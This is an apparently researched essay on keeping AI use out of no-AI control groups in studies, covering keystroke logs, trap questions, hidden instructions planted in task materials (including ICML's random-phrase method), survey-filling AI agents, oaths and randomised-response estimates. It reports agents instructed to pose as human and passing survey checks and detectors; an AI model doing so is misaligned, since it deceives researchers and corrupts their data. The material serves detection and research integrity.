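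A restriction on AI use can lower the quality of responses and still be working. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* found that workers who were asked not to use AI wrote summaries containing fewer of the abstract's essential keywords. This may be the right result for a control group, which is meant to show how people do without AI. But if participants give one-word answers because they are annoyed, the control group will look worse than people who were trying, and the trial will exaggerate the benefit of AI.

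### False alarms

Honest people can produce suspicious logs. Someone who drafts in Word, or resumes work done offline, may paste the whole text at once. Dictation produces text without typing, and accessibility tools that predict words or phrases reduce key presses. Prolific's *How do I prevent AI generated responses in my study* warns that typing-speed and screen-focus checks are noisy on their own and wrongly flag fast typists and people working from notes.

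These errors affect some groups more than others. Excluding everyone whose keystrokes don't match their text could remove many of the disabled participants who rely on dictation. People writing in a second language pause and revise differently from native speakers, so Davalos and Zhang recommend measuring false positive rates separately for such groups before using a check. A supervised pilot without AI would provide the logs needed to measure them.

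Researchers can prevent some false alarms by asking participants to write directly in the answer box and asking before the task whether they use dictation or accessibility tools. In a trial that allows ordinary websites, leaving the page should not count against participants. If the page opened those websites in a built-in search window, leaving it would be a better indicator of possible AI use.

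Automatic penalties are riskier than flags that a person reviews. In the experiments in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, participants worked in full-screen mode, and the page ended the session of anyone who left it five times. Long inactivity or a failed attention check could also end a session. A handful of people who had made a real effort were removed this way, and the researchers paid them after reviewing their complaints. In the second experiment, these measures excluded 18 people from the no-AI groups and 17 from the AI groups. The similar numbers are reassuring but don't guarantee that the remaining groups were still comparable.

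### Consent and privacy

A behavioural log can contain more than participants mean to share. Draft histories keep sentences people typed and then deleted. A record of pasted text could include a password or a private message that someone pasted by mistake.

WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide* recommends that keystroke logs record only the pattern of input, such as whether someone typed or pasted, and never anything sensitive. Xu and Malkin, however, also recorded what people typed, copied and pasted, because their rule depends on whether pasted text came from the survey. As a compromise, the survey page could make that comparison on the participant's own computer and send the researchers only the result and the number of words. This would protect privacy better, but nobody could later check the pasted text for fragments of a chatbot conversation.

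Participants should know about the log before they agree to take part. Xu and Malkin's consent form listed their internet addresses, typing, clicks and mouse movements, and everyone got paid whether or not they seemed to have used AI. For the essay trial, the notice could be quite short:

> While you write, this page saves a draft of your essay every ten seconds. It also records when you press a key, copy, paste or leave the page. It can't record what you do in other windows or on other devices. We use these records only to check how people wrote their essays, and we will delete them a year after the study ends. Please write in the box, not in another program. If you use dictation or an accessibility tool, tick here so we can take it into account. We will pay you regardless of what the records show.

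Such a notice may discourage some people from using AI, which is welcome in a control group. Both groups should see the notice and be recorded in the same way, because people may write differently when they know they are being watched.

Davalos and Zhang also suggest that students should be able to see the same timeline as their teachers, and that teachers should discuss a flag with the student before drawing a conclusion. In an online trial, researchers could ask a flagged participant for an explanation before deciding what to do with the answer.

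### When the assistant works inside the browser

Most of these rules assume that people copy AI text from another window. Embedded AI can insert text directly, so a participant may never copy anything or leave the page. Draft histories can still help if the text arrives in a large block. *Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews* (2026), a study of an introductory programming course, counted any edit that added more than two characters as a paste, including AI suggestions that students accepted in their code editor. It did not count two-character edits because the editor adds closing brackets automatically. The limit would have to be higher for essays, since an ordinary spelling correction can replace a whole word.

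AI agents that complete a survey on their own are harder to detect, because some enter text in ways that resemble typing. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, ran nine agents through the same survey 40 times each. Paste logging caught two of the agents on every run and never caught the other seven. Xu and Malkin found that one agent produced text without any of the usual keyboard events, so the absence of those events can also be a clue.

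Agents may still answer differently from people. In the nine-agent study, the agents' average differed from the human average more in the content of written answers than in timing or ratings. But a difference between averages doesn't mean researchers can pick out individual agents. In *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) had agents imitate particular respondents from three surveys conducted before 2020. Existing AI-text detectors did little better than guessing.

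Wang and colleagues had more success by looking at all of a respondent's answers together. People tended to skip optional questions and to mix long answers with very short ones. In a survey about mental health, people typically answered two of the open questions, while the agents answered ten. In a survey of doctoral students, a person's shortest answer was typically two words long, while an agent's was six.

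The researchers combined four such patterns into a score for each respondent, using five people's full sets of answers as a reference. When an agent was compared with a person, the agent received the more suspicious score 75% of the time, compared with 61% for the best existing detectors. With the cut-off set to wrongly flag 5% of people, the method caught 28% of the agents. It needs several open-ended answers from each participant, so it would not help in the essay trial, where each student writes only one text.

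## Do trap questions and hidden instructions catch AI use?

Researchers can also build checks for AI use into the task itself, such as trap questions, which people and chatbots tend to answer differently, and hidden instructions, which only a chatbot is likely to read and follow. Both catch some AI use, and a well-designed hidden instruction almost never flags an honest person. But people who know about these checks can evade them, so passing them, like having a clean behavioural log, is only weak evidence that someone didn't use AI.

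### Why attention checks no longer separate people from models

Online surveys have long included attention checks, such as an item that tells people to select "disagree" whatever they think. Someone who clicks at random will probably fail it. Comprehension checks similarly ask about a text participants have just read. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* points out that researchers designed such checks to catch inattentive people, whereas language models follow complex instructions reliably. According to *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, AI agents can now pass nearly all conventional quality checks, so careful, coherent answers no longer show that a person wrote them.

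Xu and Malkin included an ordinary comprehension check in their survey about drones. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all answered it correctly when the researchers tested them, but only 67% of the participants suspected of using AI did, compared with 91% of the others. Xu and Malkin think some people used a chatbot for the written answers and clicked through the multiple-choice questions themselves without reading them.

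The check could therefore still find careless participants, but anyone who gave the question to a chatbot would have passed. Excluding people who fail could even increase the share of AI users in a control group, if AI users pass more often than honest participants who are tired or distracted.

### Questions that people and chatbots answer differently

Xu and Malkin had more success with two open questions. One asked for the shape of a red ball, and the other asked, "If you could have dinner with anyone, who would it be?" They added the red-ball question because, in their pilot, students who used a language model had answered an attention check differently from the rest.

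| Answer | 46 suspected AI users | 153 other participants |
|---|---|---|
| The ball is a "sphere" or "spherical" | 80.4% | At most 31.4% |
| More than one word about the ball | 41.3% | 5.9% |
| Dinner with a scientist | 16 people (35%) | 1 person (0.7%) |
| Dinner with a performer | 1 person (2%) | 19.0% |
| Dinner with a friend, relative or other personal connection | 28.3% | 39.9% |

Of the other participants, 68.6% called the ball "round" or a "circle", so at most 31.4% can have called it a sphere. Suppose that 20 of the essay trial's 200 control students use AI, and that everyone answers as these participants did. Flagging "sphere" would catch 16 users but also up to 57 honest students. Flagging scientists in answers to the dinner question would catch about seven users and flag about one honest student. The dinner question is therefore useful supporting evidence, but the ball question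 would be a poor reason to exclude anyone. These figures are uncertain because nearly all the suspected users came from MTurk, and Xu and Malkin didn't know who had used AI.

A trap question also detects AI use only on that question. A student who gets an essay outline from a chatbot has no reason to give it a trap question about a red ball. Trap questions work better in surveys, where someone may give every question to a chatbot, than in a single long task.

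Other trap questions rely on mistakes that models make. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines are equally long, but the arrowheads at their ends make one look longer. If researchers alter the picture so that one line really is longer, a model may recognise the famous illusion and answer that they are equal. *Searching for survey bots* (Gasior, 2026) cites tests by Felipe Affonso in which models failed this task 94% of the time and people passed it 93% of the time. Gasior's employer, the survey company Conjointly, gave a set of such tasks to 200 Americans in March 2026. After excluding people who rushed, it estimated that at most 2 to 3% were bots, and Gasior suspects that many of those were inattentive people.

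The nine AI agents that Rilla and colleagues tested in early 2026 did much better on a similar item, failing it in 14% of runs on average, and two never failed. The two tests show that a trap can work on one model and be almost useless on another. They used different pictures and models, so they don't show that models improved.

Researchers can also ask a question that a model can answer easily but most people can't, which Research Live's *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution* calls a "reverse shibboleth". A correct answer then suggests AI use. The method works best in a closed-book study, because control participants who may use ordinary websites can look up the answer without breaking any rule.

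All these signals become less reliable as models change. In Xu and Malkin's informal tests, ChatGPT often suggested dinner with Leonardo da Vinci, Gemini suggested Ada Lovelace and Grok suggested Elon Musk. The next version of each might suggest someone else. Every major AI company released new models after Xu and Malkin finished collecting their data and before they finished analyzing it. Publishing a trap can also make it stop working sooner, since it warns participants and shows developers a mistake to correct.

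Researchers therefore need to write new questions and try them on both current chatbots and supervised people shortly before the trial. Zhang and colleagues tried 12 tests for detecting AI agents on 211 people in person. More than 16% of these people failed some of the tests. Had the tests not been tried on people in person, researchers could have mistaken such failures for signs of AI.

### Instructions that only a model should read

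Researchers can hide a request for an unusual phrase in text too faint or small for a person to notice. A chatbot may receive that text when a participant pastes in a web page or uploads a file. If the phrase turns up in the answer, a chatbot probably wrote it. Computer scientists call this technique prompt injection. *Safeguarding Crowdsourcing Surveys* (Wang, Kernan Freire and colleagues, 2025) reports that the technique detected AI-written survey answers with over 98% effectiveness, using models that are now old.

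The choice of phrase matters. If every student's task contained a request for the same phrase, the check would also flag any honest student who happened to use it. Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*, solve this problem by choosing the phrase at random. In the essay trial, a version of their method would work like this:

1. Make a list of 1,000 unusual phrases that could plausibly appear in an essay.
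2. For each control student, pick one phrase at random and hide a request for it in that student's copy of the task.
3. When the essays come in, count how many phrases from the list each one contains, without checking which phrase the student was assigned.
4. Flag an essay only if it contains the student's own assigned phrase.

Honest students don't see the request, so the random choice can't affect what they write. If an honest essay happens to contain k of the W phrases on the list, then:

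**probability of a false flag = k / W**

With one matching phrase and a list of 1,000, the probability of a false positive is 0.1%. The formula holds whatever the student's writing style, whereas an AI-text detector may wrongly flag every text by someone who naturally writes like a chatbot.

The probability of flagging any honest student in the group, called the family-wise error rate, is at most the sum of the individual probabilities. If the 200 essays contain ten matches in total, that sum is 10/1,000, or 1%. If there are too many matches, researchers can leave out the essays or phrases responsible for most of them, as long as they do so before looking at the assigned phrases.

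The Bonferroni correction, the usual adjustment for testing many people at once, would divide the allowed error equally among the essays. With 10,000 essays and a 1% limit, each could have only a one-in-a-million chance of a false flag. A list of 1,000 phrases can't make false flags that rare, so the researchers couldn't flag anyone. Rao and colleagues avoid the problem by counting the matches that actually occur. They tested their method on over 10,000 peer reviews without a false positive.

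Zhang and colleagues' results show why a long list is important. They hid instructions to give particular unlikely answers, including one to a multiple-choice question. At least two of the 211 people tested in person failed these checks, even though they were supervised. People can pick an odd option by accident, but they are very unlikely to write a random rare phrase.

It is harder to predict how much AI use hidden instructions will catch. In Rao and colleagues' most successful version, 98.6% of AI-written reviews included an invented citation specified in the hidden text. Rilla and colleagues put six hidden instructions in one survey. One instruction caught five of the nine AI agents on every run, while the other five instructions together caught an agent once in 1,800 opportunities. Researchers need to test the exact instruction they plan to use on the tools that participants are likely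 to have.

In an uplift study, the hidden instruction should appear only in the control group's materials. Students in the treatment group are supposed to use the chatbot, so the instruction would put odd phrases into their essays and could reveal to the markers who was in which group. A separate pilot can measure how often chatbots follow the instruction.

### Hidden instructions at a conference

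The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) used this method on its own peer reviewers in 2026. The organisers had first run two small surveys of past reviewers about the rules. In the second, which 74 people answered, about 40% strongly preferred a complete ban on language models, and about 30% strongly preferred letting reviewers use them to understand papers and polish reviews. ICML adopted both rules, as Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025) explain in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*. The ban applied only to reviewers who had chosen it or said they would accept either rule. The organisers also announced in advance that they planned to use automated tools to help detect AI use.

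*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers hid an instruction in each paper's PDF to include two particular phrases in the review. They picked the two phrases at random for each paper from a dictionary of 170,000 that they had compiled, so the probability of picking any particular pair was below one in ten billion. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most models followed such instructions over 80% of the time. A person checked every match, in case the reviewer had noticed the instruction and was only pointing it out.

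The organisers found that 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use a language model had used one in a total of 795 reviews. ICML requires one author of each submission to be nominated as a reviewer, and 398 of the 506 had this role. The organisers rejected the 497 papers linked to those 398 reviewers, about 2% of all submissions. They also deleted the 795 reviews and removed 51 reviewers who had used AI in more than half of their reviews. They estimated a one in 10,000 chance that they had wrongly flagged any reviews.

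The 795 reviews were about 1% of all reviews at the conference, but this is a lower bound on rule-breaking. The total includes reviews by people who were allowed some AI use, so the share among those under the ban must have been higher. The method also mainly catches careless users, who give the PDF to a chatbot and paste its output into the review. Some models ignore the instructions, and the method was publicly known for almost the whole review period.

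This result is discouraging for anyone relying on participants' agreement. The reviewers were researchers who had accepted the ban when they could have chosen the other rule, and most of those caught had papers at stake.

### Objections to covert traps

NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, also hid instructions in papers in 2026, and some reviewers objected. In The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), the computer scientist Sören Auer argues that setting traps on the assumption of bad faith damages the trust that peer review depends on. Sara Atito, an AI researcher, says that using hidden prompts places too much blame on reviewers and won't solve peer review's bigger problems.

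Nihar Shah, who was ICML's scientific integrity chair and helped develop the random-phrase method, replies that hidden prompts are "viable and feasible". The prompts identified hundreds of people who broke the rule, and he reports "overwhelming support" from researchers who were tired of pasted AI reviews.

Shah has good evidence that the method works, but its popularity doesn't fully answer Auer's objection. People can welcome a trap for careless reviewers and still trust the organisers less when they find one in their own papers. In a trial, participants who feel tricked might drop out or make less effort. Advance notice weakens this objection considerably, and ICML's reviewers had notice and a choice of rules.

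Atito also found the same prompt in all four papers she reviewed for NeurIPS. One of its required phrases was "The claims of the paper", which an honest reviewer could easily write. The guarantee against false flags applies only if the phrases vary at random. The NeurIPS organisers declined to discuss the details because doing so would make the method less effective.

A hidden instruction is also a mild form of deception, so researchers should describe it in their application for ethics approval. Committees usually want to know why the deception is necessary and how participants will learn about it afterwards. They can still approve it, as a University of Chicago committee did for Zhang and colleagues' study. For the essay trial, the consent form could state that the task contains checks for AI use and that the researchers will explain them when the whole study ends. Explaining them to each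 student who finishes would warn those who hadn't yet taken part.

A more serious problem is that screen readers, which read pages aloud for people who are blind or have poor sight, may include text that is invisible on the screen. An honest participant could hear the hidden instruction, take it for part of the task and follow it. The one-in-10,000 figure doesn't cover this mistake, because it holds only if honest participants never encounter the instruction.

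Auer's experience shows that honest readers can come across these instructions. He sometimes converts PDFs into Word documents, which made some of the prompts visible. He assumed that a paper's authors had planted them to influence AI reviewers, and at first rejected the paper. He reversed the rejection after finding prompts in a second paper and reading about them online.

Researchers can reduce the risk by testing the task with a screen reader, offering every participant a version without hidden text, and asking flagged participants for an explanation, as with suspicious logs. For some studies, these precautions may take more effort than the trap is worth.

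### Agents that complete whole surveys

In *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026), Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues looked for AI agents among 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. Their software flagged 11 to 16% of respondents on MTurk and at most 1% on every other platform. The flagged MTurk respondents looked more like older bots, which fill in surveys from a fixed script, than AI agents. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the flagged answers were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, whereas real AI agents outperformed people on nearly all the study's quality measures.

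Prolific funded the study, employs two of its authors and built the detector. In a trial run, the detector recognised all 125 surveys completed by agents and flagged none of the 124 completed by people. But Sean Westwood, a political scientist who has shown that an agent can pass survey checks, objects that outsiders can't test it. The low rates suggest false positives are rare, but don't show how many unfamiliar agents the detector missed.

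Zhang and colleagues' study, published in October 2026, gives higher figures. It counts anyone who failed at least one of the five tests that best separated agents from people: typing patterns, a reverse shibboleth, two hidden instructions and reCAPTCHA, a Google service that estimates whether a visitor is a bot.

| Where the participants came from | Failed at least one test |
|---|---|
| Tested in person | 2.4% |
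| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics | 19.6% |
| MTurk, through CloudResearch | 41.0% |

Not everyone who failed was an agent, since people who looked up answers or pasted text could fail too. This may explain much of the gap between the two studies. The difference between Prolific and the people tested in person could also be due to chance. In a no-AI control group, an agent completing the task and a person pasting in a chatbot's answers are both contamination, so the distinction matters less. But someone who looked up a fact on an ordinary website may have broken no rule.

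Agents often disclose AI use if a survey includes a question about it. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin ran three commercial agents through versions of their drone survey 270 times. Gemini refused every time. Claude and Perplexity completed 63 surveys between them and disclosed AI use in 61, although they twice named the wrong AI. Adding a request not to use AI reduced completions from 17 of 30 surveys to none of 30 for Claude, and from 21 to seven for Perplexity.

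These results depend on what the user tells the agent. Rilla and colleagues told their agents to present themselves as human, and only one of the nine regularly disclosed AI use, doing so in 40% of its runs. Purpose-built agents have passed standard attention checks. In one case, they also passed every AI-specific test they faced, though the designer knew the tests in advance.

That last agent cost $6.23 per survey, in a study that paid participants $1. Cost may be one reason agents are still rare, but it isn't a dependable safeguard. Rilla and colleagues' ready-made agents cost at most $1.81 per survey, and three of them ran on the researchers' own computer for little more than the price of electricity.

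## Do participants keep promises and tell the truth about AI use?

Researchers can use logs, detectors and traps to check for AI use without relying on participants' word. They can also ask participants to promise before the task not to use AI, or to report after it whether they did. The evidence suggests that promises reduce AI use modestly. Reports miss a good deal of it, but researchers can estimate a group's rate better if they ask in a way that conceals each person's answer.

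### Oaths in experiments on lying

Researchers were testing promises long before chatbots, mostly with games in which people earn more by lying. *Do truth-telling oaths improve honesty in crowd-working?* (Jacquemet, James and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment with 1,366 MTurk workers, who earned a dollar for a survey plus ten cents for every head they reported from ten coin flips that nobody else saw. The researchers first asked about half of the workers to swear on their honour to answer truthfully, and all but two agreed.

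Without the oath, 17.8% of workers claimed ten heads in ten coin flips, compared with 12.9% with it. A fair coin produces that result about once in a thousand tries. The average claim fell from 6.33 heads to 6.06. Honest reports would average five, so the oath removed only about a fifth of the exaggeration.

The oath had no clear effect on whether people did the work at all. About 42% of the workers who hadn't sworn finished too quickly to have flipped a coin ten times, compared with 40% of those who had sworn. Giving an essay to a chatbot is more like skipping the flips than misreporting them, so this result is discouraging. But the workers had sworn only to answer truthfully, not to flip the coin, and they swore before they knew what the task was.

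The wording of a promise may therefore matter. Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2024), in *I Solemnly Swear I’m Up To Good*, compared 21 oaths in a study of 21,506 people in Britain and the United States. Participants earned money in a sorting task, reported their income and paid 35% of the reported amount in "tax", which went to the Red Cross. These are some of the results:

| What participants promised or acknowledged | Under-reported their income | Reported no income |
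|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.3% | 9.4% |
| To give honest information in the study | 27.5% | 8.4% |
| The same, "upon my honor" | 28.1% | 7.2% |
| The same, to earn the trust of fellow citizens | 28.8% | 9.5% |
| The same, and that misreporting is forbidden | 21.5% | 4.8% |
| To give honest information when reporting income from the sorting task | 18.5% | 4.8% |

The most effective oath named the exact behaviour, while appeals to honour and trust did little. Naming the behaviour worked better when people retyped the oath than when they ticked a box, although retyping made little difference for most oaths. The ranking is provisional, because no wording was significantly better than the basic oath once the researchers allowed for the number of comparisons.

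For the essay trial, these results suggest asking students to promise "I will write this essay without using generative AI" rather than "I will take part honestly". Suppose 20 of the 200 control students would otherwise use AI secretly. If the promise reduced that number by the same proportion as the best oath reduced under-reporting, about 12 would still use it. If these secret users gained as much as the treatment group, the measured benefit of the chatbot would rise from 5.4 points to about 5.6, compared with a true benefit of six. The improvement is small, but a promise is worth including because it takes almost no effort.

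### Which lies an oath prevents

Even that calculation may be optimistic. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* reports a small overall effect of about an eighth of a standard deviation across seven studies. In one study, the oath increased dishonesty.

Oaths also seem to influence some people more than others. In the tax games reported in *Who'll stop lying under oath?* (Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues, 2020), an oath reduced the number of people who lied partially but not the number of chronic liars. If AI use follows the same pattern, a promise might deter a student tempted to ask for an outline, but not one planning to paste in a whole essay. The students who still used AI would then be the ones whose scores it changes most.

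People also need to see the forbidden act as wrong. In *Truth Telling Under Oath*, Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues (2019) found that an oath halved the number of falsehoods when the experiment called them lies, but had a weaker effect when the wording was neutral. *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?* describes a game in which an oath more than halved selfish lies but did much less to prevent lies that benefited both players. A control student might think that a better essay helps the researchers, and so consider AI use harmless. The researchers should explain that an essay written with AI would spoil the comparison.

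### Signing at the top or at the bottom

A well-known paper from 2012 claimed that people are more honest if they sign a declaration at the top of a form, before filling it in, than at the bottom. Governments tried the idea on their own forms. The paper's evidence came from two laboratory experiments, with 101 and 60 people, and data on 13,488 customers of a car insurer.

*Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) reports six new studies with 5,794 people, none of which found that signing first reduced dishonesty. One of the six repeated the first laboratory experiment with 1,235 people. The team, which included all five of the original authors, also noticed that the odometer readings of the insurer's two groups of customers had differed by about 15,000 miles before the experiment began, which random assignment should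 have prevented. The journal retracted the 2012 paper in 2021, after other researchers found evidence that someone had fabricated the insurance data.

The failed replication concerns where people sign, and Kristal and colleagues make no claim about whether signing is better than not signing. A promise not to use AI has to come before the task anyway, because a signature at the end can't prevent AI use that has already happened. In the tax study by Zickfeld and colleagues, oaths taken immediately before people reported their income worked slightly better than oaths taken earlier in the session. Nobody knows how long the effect lasts, so researchers running a trial for weeks should probably ask for the promise again at each session.

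### Asking people not to use AI

The most direct evidence on AI comes from the experiment with 720 Prolific workers in *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*. It combined three versions of the instructions with three versions of the task page. The indirect request asked workers to summarise the abstract in their own words. The direct request told them not to use ChatGPT or other AI models and said the researchers would monitor whether they did. The table shows the detector's estimate of AI use in each of the nine groups.

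| Request | No obstacle | Abstract shown as an image | Copy and paste disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

Each figure has a margin of error of around four to seven points, so the averages are more informative. Across the three page versions, the direct request lowered AI use by about six points. The indirect request lowered it by two, which could be due to chance. Showing the abstract as an image lowered AI use by about eight points, and disabling copy and paste lowered it by seven. Even with a direct request and an obstacle, about one worker in six still used AI. Chatbots have changed a lot since July 2023, so the obstacles are probably less effective now.

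The direct request was also a warning, so some workers may have complied because the researchers asked, and others because they thought they would be caught. The experiment can't separate these two effects. General awareness of being studied didn't seem to matter, since workers who knew of earlier research on AI use in crowdwork used it about as much as the rest. But people who often used ChatGPT in daily life were about 19 percentage points more likely to use it for the task.

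Xu and Malkin tested a pledge in their drone survey. On a separate page, they explained that they wanted the real opinions of real people and asked participants to agree to complete the survey without AI. Nobody who saw this page was suspected of using AI, but the sample was too small to show that the pledge worked, and hundreds of ICML reviewers broke a similar agreement.

Their pledge let participants say instead that they couldn't guarantee not to use AI. That answer gives researchers valuable information without harming either side. In a trial, researchers should ask everyone this question before random assignment. If they asked only the control group and then excluded those who wouldn't promise, the two groups would no longer be comparable.

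### Who admits it afterwards

Researchers can test reports of AI use by looking at what people say when other evidence suggests they used it. The following table shows results from two of the studies. The evidence is an impossibly fast completion time or traces of ChatGPT's web page in the first row, and suspicious copying and pasting in the others.

| Study | People with evidence of AI use | Number who admitted it |
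|---|---|---|
| *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, Prolific | 31 | 11 |
| Xu and Malkin, Prolific | 5 | 0 |
| Xu and Malkin, MTurk, pasting allowed | 39 | 17 |

In every case, fewer than half of the participants who used AI admitted it, even though participants in both studies were promised that their answer wouldn't affect their pay. A denial is therefore weak evidence that someone didn't use AI. The same applies to self-reports at the end of safety trials, including the low AI use that Hong and colleagues' internet-only group reported.

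Asking participants whether they used AI is still worthwhile, because some admit to use that other checks miss. In the 720-worker experiment, another 31 people said they had used AI even though neither the detector nor the other signs had flagged them.

An admission isn't always true, though. Among Xu and Malkin's MTurk participants, 38.8% said they had used AI in the ordinary survey and 31.4% in the version that blocked pasting. None of the 150 people on Prolific said they had. MTurk participants may have used AI more and minded admitting it less, but some were probably clicking answers at random. Researchers might want to discard those people's answers, but shouldn't count them as AI users.

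People seem more willing to admit AI use in general than in the study they are doing. About a third of the Prolific participants surveyed by Zhang, Xu and Alvero said they had at some point used AI to answer open-ended questions. Asking about any past use is broader than asking about the current study, so the difference doesn't prove that Xu and Malkin's participants lied. But admitting AI use in someone else's study also carries less risk.

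Participants may also hide AI use for reasons other than money. *Secret Use of Large Language Model (LLM)* (2024) analysed 125 cases in which people described hiding their AI use, often in academic writing or at work. They did so mainly because of how they judged their own use and how they expected others to judge it. Promising full payment addresses neither concern, so researchers who want honest answers also need to avoid sounding disappointed by them.

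### What students say about themselves and their peers

Another way to reduce embarrassment is to ask people about others. Ling, Kale and Imas (2026), in *Underreporting of AI use*, surveyed 338 university students about their own AI use and their peers'. About 60% said they used AI themselves, but their answers about their peers put the figure at about 90%.

If the students surveyed are typical and everyone answers accurately, the two figures should match. One explanation for the gap is social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make one look good. If the 90% figure is right, a third of the students who use AI denied it. But students may also overestimate how many of their peers use AI, because they hear about ChatGPT from friends who talk about it constantly and not from friends who never use it. Students who are uneasy about using AI may also take comfort in believing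 that everybody does. If the true figure were 75%, a fifth of users would have denied it, and students' overestimates of their peers' use would explain the rest of the gap.

Ling, Kale and Imas asked students to explain the gap, and concluded from their answers that social desirability bias is a key cause. The answers support this interpretation, but the students were guessing why their peers would lie. The low rate of admission among people with suspicious logs is better evidence of under-reporting. I would treat 60% as a minimum and 90% as a rough maximum.

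Asking participants about their peers' AI use could help in a trial where they can see one another, such as one in a classroom. People in an online study have never met the rest of the control group and would have to guess.

### The list experiment

Researchers could adapt the list experiment that Sehgal and colleagues ran on Prolific. In the essay trial, they could randomly split the 200 control students into two halves and ask both how many of these statements are true of them:

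- I have a younger sister.
- I have been to France.
- I made a written plan before I started the essay.
- I finished with time to spare.

Students would be randomly split into two halves and asked how many statements on a list are true of them. Both halves would see the same four statements, and one half would also see "I used a chatbot or another AI tool to help with this essay." Because the split is random, the first four statements should be true equally often in both halves. If the average count is 1.8 for the short list and 1.9 for the long one, the extra 0.1 must come from the fifth statement, which gives an estimate that 10% of students used AI. A student who answers "two" doesn't reveal which two statements are true.

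Nguyen and Goto (2024), in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, used this method at a Vietnamese university in May 2023. One group of 457 students saw four harmless statements, such as one about plans for summer courses. Another 467 saw the same four plus one saying they had used ChatGPT to cheat on assignments or tests. The average counts were 1.821 and 2.058, so an estimated 23.7% had cheated this way. The researchers then asked the first group directly, since those students hadn't yet seen the sensitive statement, and only 9.6% admitted cheating.

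The students had good reason to hide cheating, since a first offence meant failing the subject and a repeat offence could mean expulsion. But the estimate has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 37%. A third group saw a statement about intending to cheat with ChatGPT in future, and the list and the direct question produced similar rates, 21.6% and 22.5%. Perhaps students conceal past cheating more than an intention to cheat, although chance could also explain some of the difference.

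Estimates for small subgroups can be impossible. Nguyen and Goto estimate that about 33% of women in the later years of their degrees had cheated, 43 percentage points more than among women in the first two years. This implies a rate of about minus 10% for the women in the first two years.

The method works only if people count honestly and the extra statement doesn't change how they count the others. It also doesn't protect anyone for whom all five statements are true, because answering "five" reveals AI use. Researchers should include one statement that is true of almost everyone and one that is true of almost nobody. Careless answers can also distort the estimate. People who pick a number at random will average 2 on a list of four statements and 2.5 on a list of five, so if a tenth of participants did this, the estimated rate of AI use would be 5% even if nobody had used it.

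Sample size is the main obstacle. Counts in the Vietnamese study had a standard deviation of about one. With that spread, splitting 200 control students in half would give a margin of error of 28 percentage points, making the estimate nearly useless. Cutting the margin to five points would take about 6,100 people. The method is better suited to measuring AI use across a whole platform than in one trial.

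### Randomised response

Randomised response protects people by adding chance to their answers. The statistician Stanley Warner proposed the idea in 1965, and a common version works like this:

1. Each student rolls a die where the researchers can't see it.
2. A student who rolls a one answers "yes", whatever they did.
3. A student who rolls a six answers "no", whatever they did.
4. Everyone else truthfully answers whether they used AI for the essay.

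Let p be the share of students who used AI and Y the share who answer "yes". One-sixth of the group say "yes" because of the die. Another four-sixths answer truthfully, and a share p of them say "yes". Therefore:

Y = 1/6 + (4/6)p

Subtracting 1/6 from both sides and dividing by 4/6 gives:

**p = (Y − 1/6) / (4/6) = (6Y − 1) / 4**

If 47 of the 200 control students say "yes", Y is 23.5% and the estimate of p is about 10%. This is the same correction as for an AI-text detector. Here, the die sets the false positive rate at one in six and the detection rate at five in six by design.

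A student who answers "yes" can always blame the die. If 10% of the group used AI, only about 36% of those who say "yes" did. But the noise that protects them also makes the estimate less precise:

margin of error = 1.96 × 1.5 × √(Y(1 − Y)/n)

Here n is the number of students, and the factor of 1.5 comes from dividing by 4/6. For 200 students the margin is about nine percentage points, compared with four for a direct question that everyone answers honestly. Matching the direct question's precision would take about four and a half times as many students. Randomised response is still far more precise than a list experiment of the same size.

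However, the dice method requires more trust. Students who didn't use AI still have to say "yes" if they roll a one, and some will refuse. If nobody used AI and a fifth of the students who rolled a one said "no", the formula would estimate AI use at minus 5%. Others may not bother to roll. In the coin-flip study by Jacquemet and colleagues, over 40% of MTurk workers skipped the flips, so I would not rely on dice on MTurk. The method probably works best in a room where someone can explain it and hand out the dice.

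Because neither method identifies individuals, researchers can use them to check other estimates of how common AI use is, but not to decide whose essay to exclude. If the logs flag 3% of a large control group and randomised response gives an estimate of 15%, the logs are probably missing most of the AI use.

### Pay, penalties and amnesties

Participants can profit from AI by doing better work or by finishing sooner. A performance bonus rewards better work, so in a no-AI control group it also rewards cheating. Flat pay removes that temptation, but people paid a fixed amount per task still gain by finishing sooner. Everyone in the 720-worker experiment received flat pay, and when workers were neither asked to avoid AI nor hindered from using it, over a quarter used it.

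Paying for the time people actually spend, as the Scale AI and SecureBio study did for most people on its written tasks, removes both temptations but gives people less reason to try hard. A study of how professionals perform under pressure may need a performance bonus, and would then also need stronger checks on the control group. If researchers only want people to finish, they can pay the bonus for attending every session, which a chatbot can't do for participants.

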